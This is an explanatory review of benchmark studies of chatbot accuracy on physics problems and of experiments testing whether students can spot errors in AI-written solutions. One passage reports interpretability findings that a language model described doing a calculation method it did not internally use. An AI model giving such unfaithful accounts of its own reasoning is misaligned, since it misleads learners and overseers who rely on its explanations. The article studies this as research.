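# Can learners detect errors in chatbot solutions to physics problems?

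## What it takes to check a physics solution

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini usually answer a physics problem with a worked solution that names a principle in a sentence or two, gives a few equations, and ends with a number and its units. Students use these solutions for homework and revision. Some of them are wrong, and a wrong solution can have the same layout and confident tone as a right one.

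A typical textbook exercise is a multi-step quantitative problem. The solver chooses a principle, turns it into equations and calculates, so an early mistake makes all the later steps wrong. The reader of the solution is often a novice, meaning someone still learning that topic. A student who is quite good at circuits can still be a novice at rotation.

### One problem, two answers

A solid sphere starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a slope 2 m high. How fast is it moving at the bottom? This is a stock exercise in first-year mechanics, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Worked Example* poses it for a cylinder. Here is a wrong solution, made up for illustration:

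> Because the sphere rolls without slipping, friction does no work on it, and its total mechanical energy stays constant. The potential energy it loses therefore equals the kinetic energy it gains: mgh = ½mv². The mass cancels, which leaves v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 m/s² × 2 m) ≈ 6.26 m/s.

The remark about friction is true, and even a little sophisticated. The arithmetic is fine. The mistake sits in the energy equation, because ½mv² is only the energy of moving along the slope. A rolling sphere also spins, and spinning takes energy: ½Iω², where ω is the rate of rotation and I is the moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to change a body's spin. For a solid sphere of radius R, I = ⅖mR². Rolling without slipping ties the spin to the speed, ω = v/R, so the spin energy comes to ⅕mv². The full equation is then

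mgh = ½mv² + ⅕mv² = (7/10)mv²,

which gives v = √(10gh/7) ≈ 5.29 m/s. The wrong answer is 18% too high. It would be exactly right for a block sliding down a frictionless slope.

Many students lack the idea that the wrong solution omits. In *Student understanding of rotational and rolling motion concepts*, Rimoldini and Singh (2005) asked introductory students to compare the kinetic energies of a rolling sphere and a sliding cube with the same mass and speed. Of the 559 students outside the honours class, 39% said the kinetic energies were equal, and 44% correctly said the sphere had more. In the honours class, 92% answered correctly. The 44% is an upper limit on how many understood the idea, since many students who chose correct answers on the test could not justify them.

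### What the usual checks can do

Physicists use several quick tests to check an answer. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes tests including dimensional analysis (do the units match?), order of magnitude (is the size believable?), and special and limiting cases (does the formula give the right result when the outcome is obvious?). The University of Maryland's *Units, limits, and symmetries* adds symmetries and conservation laws, and includes exercises in which students eliminate impossible answers from a set of candidates. The table below applies such tests to both answers to the sphere problem. Energies are in joules per kilogram of sphere, and the 2 m drop supplies 19.6 J/kg.

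| Check | What to expect | 6.26 m/s (wrong) | 5.29 m/s (right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | metres per second | passes | passes |
| Order of magnitude | a believable speed for a ball on a short slope | passes (23 km/h) | passes (19 km/h) |
| Height shrinks to zero | speed shrinks to zero | passes | passes |
| Mass | no effect on the speed | passes | passes |
| Slope becomes vertical | free fall, √(2gh) | passes | seems to fail |
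| Energy, leaving out the spin | 19.6 | passes (19.6) | seems to fail (14.0) |
| Energy, including the spin | 19.6 | fails (27.4) | passes (19.6) |

Checks on units, size, zero height and mass cannot separate the two answers, because both have the form C√(gh) and differ only in C, which is 1.41 in one and 1.20 in the other. Hofmann and colleagues make the same point about the pendulum, where any formula of the form a√(l/g) passes the checks on mass and length, whatever the value of a. Morin (2007), in *Strategies for Solving Problems*, a draft textbook chapter, gives the general rule that checking units or limiting cases can show that an answer is definitely wrong but never that it is right.

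The vertical slope is a more troublesome test. Hofmann and colleagues use it as a model special case for an object sliding with friction, because at 90° nothing presses the object against the surface and it must fall freely. A student who applied the same test to the sphere would find that the wrong formula agrees exactly with free fall. The right formula would look mistaken because it doesn't include the angle and gives 5.29 m/s for any slope. To use the test safely, the student would need to know that the right formula holds only while the sphere rolls without slipping. Rimoldini and Singh explain that the sphere slides above a critical steepness, which depends on friction.

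The energy count is the only check in the table that the wrong answer fails. At 6.26 m/s, each kilogram of the sphere would have 19.6 J of energy from forward motion and 7.8 J from spin, 27.4 J in all, but the drop supplies only 19.6 J. To do this sum, a student has to know about the spin energy, and a student who knew about it would probably not have accepted the solution. Worse, a student who leaves out the spin will find that the energy balances exactly for the wrong answer and falls 5.6 J per kilogram short for the right one. According to Hofmann and colleagues, evaluating an expression requires an expectation about the situation that was obtained independently of that expression.

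Independent checking means testing a solution against something other than itself, such as one's own derivation, a textbook or a measurement. The most thorough way to do this on paper is to derive the answer by another route. For the sphere, a student can use forces instead of energy. Gravity alone would give an acceleration of g sin θ along a slope of angle θ, but friction at the point of contact holds the sphere back and makes it spin, reducing the acceleration to (5/7)g sin θ. This again gives a final speed of 5.29 m/s. A student who forgets friction will use g sin θ and get 6.26 m/s, the same wrong answer that the energy method gives if rotational energy is left out.

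Measurement avoids this problem. On a slope 4 m long and 2 m high, a sphere that reaches 5.29 m/s at the bottom takes 1.51 s to roll down, while one that reached 6.26 m/s would take 1.28 s. Anyone with a ball, a board and a phone camera could see the difference without having heard of moments of inertia, but few homework problems come with the equipment to test them.

Students rarely make even quick checks unless someone asks them to. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) found explicit, spontaneous checks in the exam solutions of only 20 of 329 students beyond the introductory level. Checking the units would have revealed an error in 78 of the solutions, but only three students wrote down such a check. Most students seem able to check units, though. In *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), 80%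 of 71 students correctly checked the units of an expression when the exam told them to. These students were checking their own exam work, so the figures only hint at what they would do with a chatbot's solutions.

### Where a chatbot's solution comes from

Chatbots run on large language models, which *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) explains in plain terms for physics teachers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text from books, articles and the web, then train it further on particular tasks and on the kinds of answer people want. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and draws the next token from that distribution.

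Nothing in this procedure by itself enforces the laws of physics. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for electrical engineers, points out that a model has no built-in way to distinguish a quantity that a trusted solver computed from one that the model generated as text, and that both read equally smoothly. So good prose is weak evidence that the physics is right. In the made-up solution above, the sentence before mgh = ½mv² would read just as well if the equation included the spin term.

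The explanation that accompanies a number may also not reflect how the chatbot produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of the company's own model, Claude. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. On a harder task, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. The study covered only simple tasks in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a student who reads "calculating, we obtain" has no way of seeing whether the model did the calculation it describes.

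Developers have nonetheless made the models much more accurate. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) lists techniques that a group of physics students learned about in class: having the model write out intermediate steps, comparing several attempts at the same problem, and passing the arithmetic to a programming language such as Python. In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, Bralin and Rebello (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They gave it 408 text-only problems from a standard textbook, five times each. It got the right final answer on all five attempts for 94% of the problems, including all 18 in the chapter on rolling, torque and angular momentum. A current chatbot would therefore very probably get the sphere right. The sphere example shows what a fluent error can look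 like, but it isn't evidence of how common such errors are.

### Two ways to misjudge a solution

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that a person judges to be right, and the false rejection rate is the share of right solutions that a person judges to be wrong. Research on how people use AI advice has different terms for these errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice.

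Neither rate is enough on its own. A student who rejects every solution has a false acceptance rate of zero, even if the student knows no physics. Overall accuracy can also mislead. A student who accepts every solution from a model that is right 94% of the time will judge 94% of the solutions correctly, but will have a false acceptance rate of 100%. Studies need to report the two rates together, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past research has often examined them separately.

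Research on fake news shows how easily suspicion can be mistaken for skill at detecting errors. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants identified 79.2% of the false news items but only 47.2% of the true ones, which gives a false acceptance rate of about 21% and a false rejection rate of about 53%. These figures are rough because each person judged only two false items and four true ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analyses experiments on an online game meant to teach people to recognise fake news. In all but two cases, the game made players more likely to call headlines fake but no better at telling fake from true. A warning that chatbots make mistakes could well have the same effect on physics students, and if a study showed them only wrong solutions, their increased suspicion would look like an improvement in detecting errors.

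A study that uses only correct solutions cannot measure how often learners accept wrong ones. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers each read a chatbot's correct solution to an electric-field problem they had just attempted. None accepted the solution as valid after one reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something first, and four withheld acceptance. The study does not give a clean false rejection rate either, because students could withhold acceptance without judging the solution wrong. Some students said they could not follow the integrals.

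### Noticing, locating and correcting

Noticing that a solution is wrong, locating the error and correcting it are separate skills. In one failure that Bralin and Rebello report, the problem asks how fast two neutron stars are moving just before they collide. The model set up the physics correctly but gave the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ as about 5.78 × 10⁵, in metres per second. The correct value is 1.826 × 10⁷, about thirty times larger. The hard part is noticing that the answer is wrong, because the units are right and few people know roughly how fast colliding neutron stars move. Once readers suspect that line, they can confirm and correct the error with a calculator.

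In the rolling sphere problem, a student who timed a real ball would notice at once that 6.26 m/s is too fast, but could still take a long time to find the error, because it is a missing term and each line of algebra and arithmetic is correct in itself. When a final answer has the wrong units, course notes from the University of Maryland suggest checking the units of the intermediate results to find the error. That does not help with the sphere, where every line has the right units. A student who did find the error would still need the moment of inertia of a solid sphere and the link between spin and speed to correct the solution.

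A student who correctly calculates 5.29 m/s and then sees 6.26 m/s from a chatbot knows that the answers disagree, but may not know which is wrong. What a study measures therefore depends on the task. Judging whether a solution is correct tests whether students notice an error, marking the faulty line tests whether they can locate it, and repairing the solution tests both of these skills as well as the ability to correct the error. This is one reason to be careful when comparing percentages from different experiments.

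How much this matters in practice depends on how often chatbots' solutions to physics problems are wrong, whether learners notice the errors, and how missed errors affect learners' answers and what they learn.

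## Benchmark tests: how often chatbots get physics wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to test how many a model gets right. Most physics benchmarks measure final-answer accuracy, which is the share of problems where the model's final answer matches the answer key, regardless of its reasoning. Scores have risen so quickly since 2023 that a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which model was tested.

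In 2023 the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer tested ChatGPT on an introductory physics course. Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* that it came close to passing but made errors that mattered for teaching. Around the same time, Wang, Burkholder, Wieman, Salehi and Haber gave ChatGPT 40 real-world problems. According to Bralin and Rebello's summary of the results, ChatGPT solved 10 of the 16 problems that stated all the necessary numbers. It solved two of the other 24, which were underspecified, meaning they left out information and the solver had to supply assumptions. It also made many calculation mistakes in both groups.

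### Textbook and exam problems

Reasoning models made fewer errors on ordinary homework. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 94% of Bralin and Rebello's 408 textbook problems on all five attempts, including every problem in the first three chapters, on measurement, straight-line motion and vectors. It did worse later in the book, solving 20 of 23 problems in the first chapter on waves, 22 of 29 in the second, and 14 of 16 in the chapter on entropy. Bralin and Rebello suggest that wave problems need more detailed calculations and that the internet may hold less material on thermodynamics than on mechanics, but they tested neither idea.

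One of the 24 failures concerns a particle that moves anticlockwise round a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is (6, 4) m/s² at one moment and (4, −6) m/s² three seconds later, before it has completed a full turn. The task is to find the radius of the circle. The two accelerations are perpendicular, so the particle has made either a quarter turn or three quarters of a turn. o3-mini considered only the quarter turn, which gives a radius of 26.3 m. But a quarter turn from the first acceleration to the second would be clockwise, so the particle has made three quarters of a turn and the radius is 2.92 m. As with the missing spin term in the rolling sphere, every line of algebra in such a solution can be correct, because the mistake is leaving out a possibility.

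In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026), the same researchers, Bralin and Rebello, tested a newer model on more of the book. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,203 problems from both volumes of Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, again five times each. It averaged about 90% overall, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on problems with images. Accuracy fell from 94% on problems the textbook labels easy to 88% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones. In the chapter on straight-line motion, o4-mini got every text-only problem right but averaged 46% on the ten with images.

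If errors were independent, a chatbot that is right 96% of the time would make at least one mistake in about a third of ten-problem sets. A chatbot that is right 79% of the time would make at least one mistake in about 90% of them.

The text-only figure is inexact, however, because another model, GPT-5, did the grading. Bralin and Rebello checked 600 of its grades and found 14 wrong. That error rate of 2.3% is not far below the 4% of text-only solutions that GPT-5 marked as incorrect. On the 18 text-only problems in the chapter on rolling, a human grader had marked all of o3-mini's solutions correct, but the newer o4-mini averaged only 91%. The newer model may actually have done worse, or GPT-5 may have marked some correct answers wrong.

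Neither study used the chatbots that most students open by default, but Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*. Late in 2025, they tested DeepSeek R1, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT 4.1 mini through the chatbots' ordinary websites, on free or standard plans. They entered ten years of free-response questions from the Advanced Placement physics exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Three physicists marked the answers with the official scoring guidelines. The models' average scores ranged from 87% to 92% on Physics 1, which is mostly mechanics, and from 83% to 92% on Physics 2, which includes electricity, optics and thermodynamics.

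Those figures are shares of the available marks, so an answer with a serious mistake in its last part could still earn most of the marks. Scores also varied widely around the averages. Claude earned full marks on the 2021 Physics 1 exam but 72% on the 2017 one. On the 2024 Physics 2 exam, Gemini got 99% and ChatGPT 70%. A student who found a chatbot reliable on one exam would have little reason to expect the same on the next.

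In roughly the same months, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) at University College London tested larger models on undergraduate problems for *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*. Human markers graded the working as well as the answer, and gave no credit for a correct final value reached through flawed steps. GPT-5.1 earned 98% or more of the marks in mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, and Gemini 3 Pro earned 97–99%. A year earlier, GPT-4o had scored 56% in electromagnetism on a somewhat larger set of questions. The group also wrote 15 new problems that required reading a diagram. GPT-5.1 scored 94–96% on these, depending on the subject, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 96–100%. Each subject had only five diagram problems, so the perfect scores are weak evidence, but the improvement over GPT-4o's 81–87% is hard to dismiss.

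### Olympiad and research problems

The strongest models can now do calculations far beyond any undergraduate course. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues asked specialists for problems from current theoretical physics with unpublished answers that were hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run scripts, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web search, it solved 46. The one problem it missed with web search required finding the differential equation that produces a given curve. None of the five models in the study solved that problem.

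The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists again, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right after the corrections. So even when an expert has a worked solution, disagreement with a strong model is no longer good evidence that the model made the mistake.

Cheaper models did much worse on the same problems. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Some of their mistakes resemble those of introductory physics students. Chandra and colleagues found that, in a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM had used a published paper's formulas that hold only in five dimensions, much as a student might apply the sliding-block equation to a rolling sphere.

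Scores fall again on longer tasks. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on derivations from research papers, most of them in four parts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right but completed only 68% of the problems without an error. That is roughly in line with the 60% expected for four-part problems if errors were independent. Across the five models, 78 of the 133 incomplete solutions failed on just one part. A nearly correct solution is hard to check because a reader who samples a few steps will probably pick correct ones.

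*FrontierPhysics* (2026), by You, Ke and colleagues, tested models on whole research projects. Its 56 tasks were based on physicists' own research, and the models had to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. No configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. The reviewers who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts attributed its failures more to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition than to gaps in physics knowledge. Few learners will ask a chatbot to do this kind of work, but the result limits how far the 49 out of 50 should be generalized.

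Models scored much lower on *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a recent Olympiad benchmark of 11,586 competition-level problems. The best model tested, Grok 4.2, answered 33.7% correctly, compared with 48.5% for prizewinning students. This comparison calls for caution because the problems came from the training materials of 15 prizewinners and the human score drew on 15 prizewinners' training records, so the students may have practised on some of the problems. The model ranking is also odd, since o3-mini, which received no diagrams, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did. Given these limitations, and because the models predate GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark does not show that today's best models fail two Olympiad problems in three.

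### Diagrams, missing information and skipped calculations

Paul and colleagues found the remaining errors mostly in questions that depend on a picture or on directions in space. In one question, a wave travels along a string, and a painted dot sits at the bottom of a trough. The dot accelerates upwards, towards the string's resting position, but all four models got the direction wrong. In another, two blocks slide from the same height down frictionless ramps of different shapes and fly off a table. According to several answers, the blocks reach the floor together because they leave the table at the same height. Both blocks do take equally long to fall from the table, but the one on the steeper ramp reaches the edge sooner.

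Misreading a diagram or graph can make the rest of a solution wrong. One exam question gave a graph of pressure against volume for two samples of gas. None of the four models read the coordinates correctly, so their values for work and energy were wrong, and all four then predicted the wrong direction of heat flow. The physicists who marked the exams also saw models confuse series and parallel branches in circuit diagrams and misapply the right-hand rule, which gives the direction of magnetic forces.

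In one problem used by Donaldson and colleagues, a diagram showed a horizontal force pushing on a block on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often misread the diagram and treated the force as parallel to the slope, which is the more common arrangement in textbooks. The resulting solution is a good answer to a different problem, so a student who does not compare it closely with the original diagram has little chance of noticing the mistake. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly avoided it.

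Missing or ambiguous information can have a similar effect. In one of Bralin and Rebello's textbook problems, air starts at a gauge pressure (pressure above atmospheric) of 103.0 kPa and expands "to a pressure of 101.3 kPa". The problem does not say whether the second figure is also a gauge pressure. In four of five attempts, o3-mini took it as the actual pressure and got 5.6 kJ of work, which matches the textbook. In the fifth, it took 101.3 kPa as a gauge pressure, so the air hardly expanded, and it got 1.8 J. Bralin and Rebello say that the fault may lie with the problem statement. A student who asked only once would have received one of these answers, with no hint that it depended on an assumption about the second pressure.

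Borse and colleagues studied the effect of missing information more closely by changing the wording of a single problem. In the problem, a hemispherical bowl spins on a frictionless surface. A small sphere, released inside the bowl, rolls down without slipping. The task is to plot the sphere's height over time. As the sphere rolls inwards, the bowl spins faster, which affects the sphere's motion. The solver therefore has to combine conservation of energy with conservation of angular momentum, then integrate the resulting equation numerically, calculating the motion in many small steps.

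The researchers gave o4-mini three versions of the problem, five times each. The full version said that the sphere starts "at its rim", meaning the bowl's rim. The underspecified version left out those three words. The third version replaced most of the description with a diagram. Two physicists scored the solutions on the Minnesota Assessment of Problem Solving, a rubric with five criteria, each graded out of 5.

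| | Full text | Three words left out | Diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful description | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Physics approach | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Application to this problem | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mathematical procedures | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Logical progression | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Result | correct height curve | wrong or misleading numbers | no numerical result |

o4-mini reached a correct quantitative answer only with the full text. With the three words missing, it neglected part of the bowl's rotational energy and part of the conservation of angular momentum, and its numerical work was usually wrong. With the diagram, it set up much of the analysis but skipped the numerical integration every time and ended by describing in words how the height would change.

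Neither of the unsuccessful versions scored below 3 on any criterion, and both got full marks for applying the physics to the specific problem. Even experts using a rubric rated the solutions as good in most respects, and a student judging their general quality would probably think well of them too. The test covered one problem and one model from 2025, so we can't estimate from it how often a few missing words will ruin a solution. But it shows that a question can look complete to the person typing it and still lack something the model needs.

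Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. When Zhang and colleagues gave their five models tools for calculation and looking things up, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 on the same problems, but conceptual errors stayed at about the same level. As chatbots get better at arithmetic, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that a calculator will not expose.

### The same mistake every time

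A student can catch some errors by asking the chatbot the same question again in a new conversation and checking whether the answer changes. In the gas problem above, a student who happened to get both answers would have noticed the error. In another early test that Bralin and Rebello describe, ChatGPT solved a problem about a mass sliding down a circular track in five of ten attempts, so a second or third attempt would often have produced a different answer from the first.

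Other errors recur when the same question is asked again. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested GPT-5.1 at Duke University on two concept inventories, which are standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics ideas whose wrong options match common student beliefs. They used 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, on mechanics, and 26 from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism, and asked each one 100 times in separate conversations. GPT-5.1 got 76% right in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

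Each time a student repeats a question, the model draws its answer from the same probability distribution. If nearly all the probability is on one wrong option, the model will keep choosing it. After 100 identical answers, the probability of that option is very likely above 97%, so a student who asked three times would get the same wrong answer each time in more than 90% of cases. Agreement between attempts is still some evidence that an answer is right, because GPT-5.1 was correct all 100 times on 11 of the mechanics questions, though it gave the same wrong answer all 100 times on two questions.

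The 76% and 57% figures are less informative about everyday use. Deutsch and Oca supplied each question as a screenshot, so the model had to read any diagrams from an image, and they restricted its output to a single letter, so it could not write out its working and build on it. The model could still use hidden reasoning before answering if that feature was on. It may have been off, because the researchers fixed the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and OpenAI's programming interface does not accept that setting for its newer reasoning models at medium or high reasoning effort. Donaldson and colleagues got 94% or more from GPT-5.1 when it could write out its steps. The questions were different, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the Duke error rate comes from the test conditions.

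Stable errors persist even under better conditions, though. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, used 21 questions about relative motion that had never appeared online, so no model could have seen them in training. They asked each question 30 times and had the models describe the picture and reason step by step before choosing an answer. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right and the larger Gemini 3 Pro 89%. GPT-5.2 got 73% with its reasoning feature off and 85–86% with it on. The average for 267 first-year physics students was 62%.

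GPT-5.2 got one question wrong in all 30 attempts. In this question, a drone flies at right angles to the path of a boat, and the task is to work out how its speed looks to someone on the boat. If the drone's speed is v and the boat's is u, the speed relative to the boat is √(v² + u²), which is always greater than v. GPT-5.2 misread the drawing and took the drone to be moving partly along the boat's direction. The answer would then depend on the values of v and u, and GPT-5.2 chose that option. Its physics was right for the scene it described. About 84% of the students answered this question correctly.

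GPT-5.2 still scored near zero on the drone question with reasoning turned on, because more reasoning cannot recover information that the model failed to take from the picture. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, where the mistake was in the physics, reasoning raised the score from 60% to 100%. On several other questions, the highest reasoning setting did worse than the medium one. When Tufino and colleagues changed "comoving" to "attached" in a question about reference frames, GPT-5.2's score without reasoning rose from 3% to 80%. A student who suspects an error may therefore learn more by rephrasing the question, or by describing the diagram in words, than by repeating it.

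### Model errors and student errors

Teachers know many student errors in advance because students tend to share misconceptions, which are stable wrong beliefs about how something works, such as the belief that motion needs a continuing force. Wheeler and Scherr, in an early study that Tufino and colleagues cite, observed that ChatGPT's wrong answers often mirrored these misconceptions. The newer models err differently. Their wrong answers to a question tended to be the same option, while students' wrong answers were spread over several. The models' wrong options also often differed from the students'. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored below 50% on five questions, counting the reworded one in its new form, and its most common wrong answer differed from the students' on all five.

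The comparison is limited because the students took the test in Italian and the models in English, and because 30 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 30 people. Still, a chatbot may fail a question that students find easy, as happened with the drone question, and correctly answer one that many students get wrong. On a question where 40% of the students chose the same wrong option, all three models were right practically every time. A student therefore cannot use the difficulty of a problem to decide when to check the chatbot's answer.

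Paying for a bigger model does not guarantee fewer errors either. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter of the two Google models, did at least as well as Gemini 3 Pro on every question. These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro in this study less than four months after releasing it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Final-answer accuracy counts a solution as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. Tufino and colleagues read the reasoning behind both correct and wrong answers, and found that some correct answers had flawed reasoning. On a question about water in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option all 30 times but misdescribed the picture in 23 of them. The misreading affected only one of the wrong options, so it didn't lower the score.

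In a version of the question with friction, GPT-5.2 without reasoning once chose the right option after arguing that the surface of the water would be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible. A benchmark would mark this answer correct, but a student who had asked for an explanation would have learned something false. The reverse also happened, though rarely. On a question about an apple that falls while a train accelerates, GPT-5.2 correctly explained why the apple moves in a straight line as seen from the train, but then chose the parabola.

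Donaldson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by marking the working. This takes far more labour than comparing final answers, which is one reason their sets had 18 and 15 problems while the o4-mini test had 1,203. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers, so some of the 49 correct answers may have come from faulty derivations, although the answers were chosen to be hard to guess.

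A chatbot's accuracy doesn't show whether a student would notice its errors. Most of the Italian students could answer the drone question themselves, so they were equipped to catch GPT-5.2's mistake. Only about 31% could answer the pendulum question, which GPT-5.2 without reasoning got wrong in 40% of its attempts. Even students who know the right answer may abandon it when a fluent solution contradicts it. To find out whether learners notice errors, researchers have to show them the wrong solutions, as Deutsch and Oca later did with two of GPT-5.1's errors.

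## Studies that show students a solution and ask if it is right

In February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, physicists at the University of Göttingen asked their students to judge some of its answers. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, analysed ratings from 97 students, most of them in their first semester. The three questions asked for explanations in words, with no multi-step calculation:

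- A solid cylinder and a hollow one, with the same mass and outer radius, roll down a slope. Which reaches the bottom first?
- Two candles stand a metre apart, one behind the other, in front of a loudspeaker playing a steady note. How do the flames move?
- Scraps of paper lie at the bottom of a glass of water. After someone stirs the water, they rise and then collect in the middle of the bottom. Why?

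Students saw four answers to each question, in random order and all attributed to ChatGPT. Three were wrong, incomplete or misleading answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote the fourth, a correct and complete explanation in the same style. Students rated every answer from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on five criteria. The researchers averaged the ratings for correctness, completeness and suitability as a model solution into a score for perceived accuracy, and the ratings for comprehensibility and quality of language into a score for the writing.

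### Recognising the right explanation

On the cylinder question, the expert answer averaged 4.03 for accuracy and 4.07 for language. The averages across all four answers were 2.59 and 3.69, so the three flawed answers must have averaged about 2.1 for accuracy and 3.6 for language. Students evidently noticed that the physics was poor even though the writing was decent. In one of the flawed answers, ChatGPT correctly picked the solid cylinder as the winner but gave the wrong reason, that its moment of inertia was larger. The solid cylinder wins because its moment of inertia is smaller, which leaves more of the energy for forward motion.

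However, most of these students had seen the same question as an exercise a few weeks earlier, along with its solution, so they could independently check ChatGPT's answers against what they remembered. A student who asks a chatbot for help because they are stuck on a new problem has no remembered solution to use for comparison.

The candle question required students to apply recent course material. The note has a frequency of 170 Hz and sound travels at 340 m/s, so the wavelength is 2 m and the candles are half a wavelength apart. The flames therefore sway in opposite directions. None of the three ChatGPT answers reached this conclusion, and one brought in the Doppler effect, which requires a moving source or listener. Students again rated the expert answer highest.

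The question about the paper scraps was new to most students and gave them more trouble. Friction slows the water near the bottom of the glass, which sets up a secondary flow that runs inwards along the bottom and carries the scraps with it. In the best-rated ChatGPT answer, a current pushes the scraps up, they sink again because they are heavier than water, and they come to rest in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". The answer leaves out the inward flow, so it doesn't explain why the scraps end up in the middle.

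As a group, students still rated the expert answer reliably higher than this one for accuracy (p = 0.01), but their preference was much less clear. The ratings for language did not differ reliably. Dahlkemper and colleagues write in their abstract that students rated the two answers as equally good, which does not quite match these results. The researchers suspect that the ChatGPT answer did well because it contained no outright false statement. If so, it resembles the missing spin term in the rolling sphere, because the reader has to notice an omission.

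Before reading the answers, each student estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on the question in an exam. The researchers then subtracted each student's average accuracy rating for the three flawed answers from their rating for the expert answer. On the cylinders and candles questions, this gap was wider for students who expected to do well, and the estimates accounted for 14% and 11% of the variation in the gap, respectively. On the paper scraps question, the estimates made no difference.

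The pattern fits the idea that people need to know a topic before they can judge an answer about it, but the measure is crude. Students often overestimate how they would do in an exam, and nobody checked these estimates by having them solve problems. The link may be missing on the hardest question because too few students knew the physics of stirred water for it to show up.

Physics faculty who rated the answers in a pilot distinguished the expert answers from the flawed ones more sharply than the students did. One still judged the expert answer about the paper scraps unsuitable, then commented that they had rushed and probably misread the question.

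### Language quality and perceived accuracy

Students who thought an answer was well written also tended to think it was accurate. The correlation between the two scores was .45 for the cylinders, .60 for the candles and .47 for the paper scraps. Squared, these correlations mean that the scores shared roughly 20%, 36% and 22% of their variation. When Dahlkemper and colleagues held the language ratings constant, the differences between the four answers explained less of the variation in accuracy ratings. On the candle question, the share fell from 49% to 26%. They conclude that good writing strongly influences how accurate an answer seems.

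That may well be true, but the correlations can't establish it. Half of the language score is comprehensibility, and a correct explanation of why flames sway is probably easier to understand than a confused one about the Doppler effect. Correct physics could therefore have raised the language score, rather than good language raising the physics score. Generous raters would also produce a correlation, because they give high marks on both scales. To isolate the effect of the prose, researchers would have to present the same physics in good and bad writing, but the Göttingen team used only one version of each answer.

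Fluent writing can also have had only a limited effect on the accuracy ratings. On the cylinder question, the flawed answers scored about one and a half points higher for language than for accuracy. If students had judged accuracy by fluency alone, the two scores would have been much closer.

All these figures are for GPT-3.5, which made blunders that a student will rarely see from a current chatbot, such as reversing the moments of inertia of two cylinders.

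### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Deutsch and Oca asked 38 engineering students at Duke University to decide whether GPT-5.1's answers to physics questions were correct. These decisions give a false acceptance rate, whereas ratings on a five-point scale do not, because raters don't have to decide whether to use the answer. The students had taken or were taking mechanics, electricity and magnetism, or both. Each saw four multiple-choice questions with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and its brief rationale. They also said how confident they were in each decision, and were told not to use AI. Two of the answers were wrong, and GPT-5.1 had made the same errors in most of its attempts at those questions.

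| GPT-5.1's answer | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

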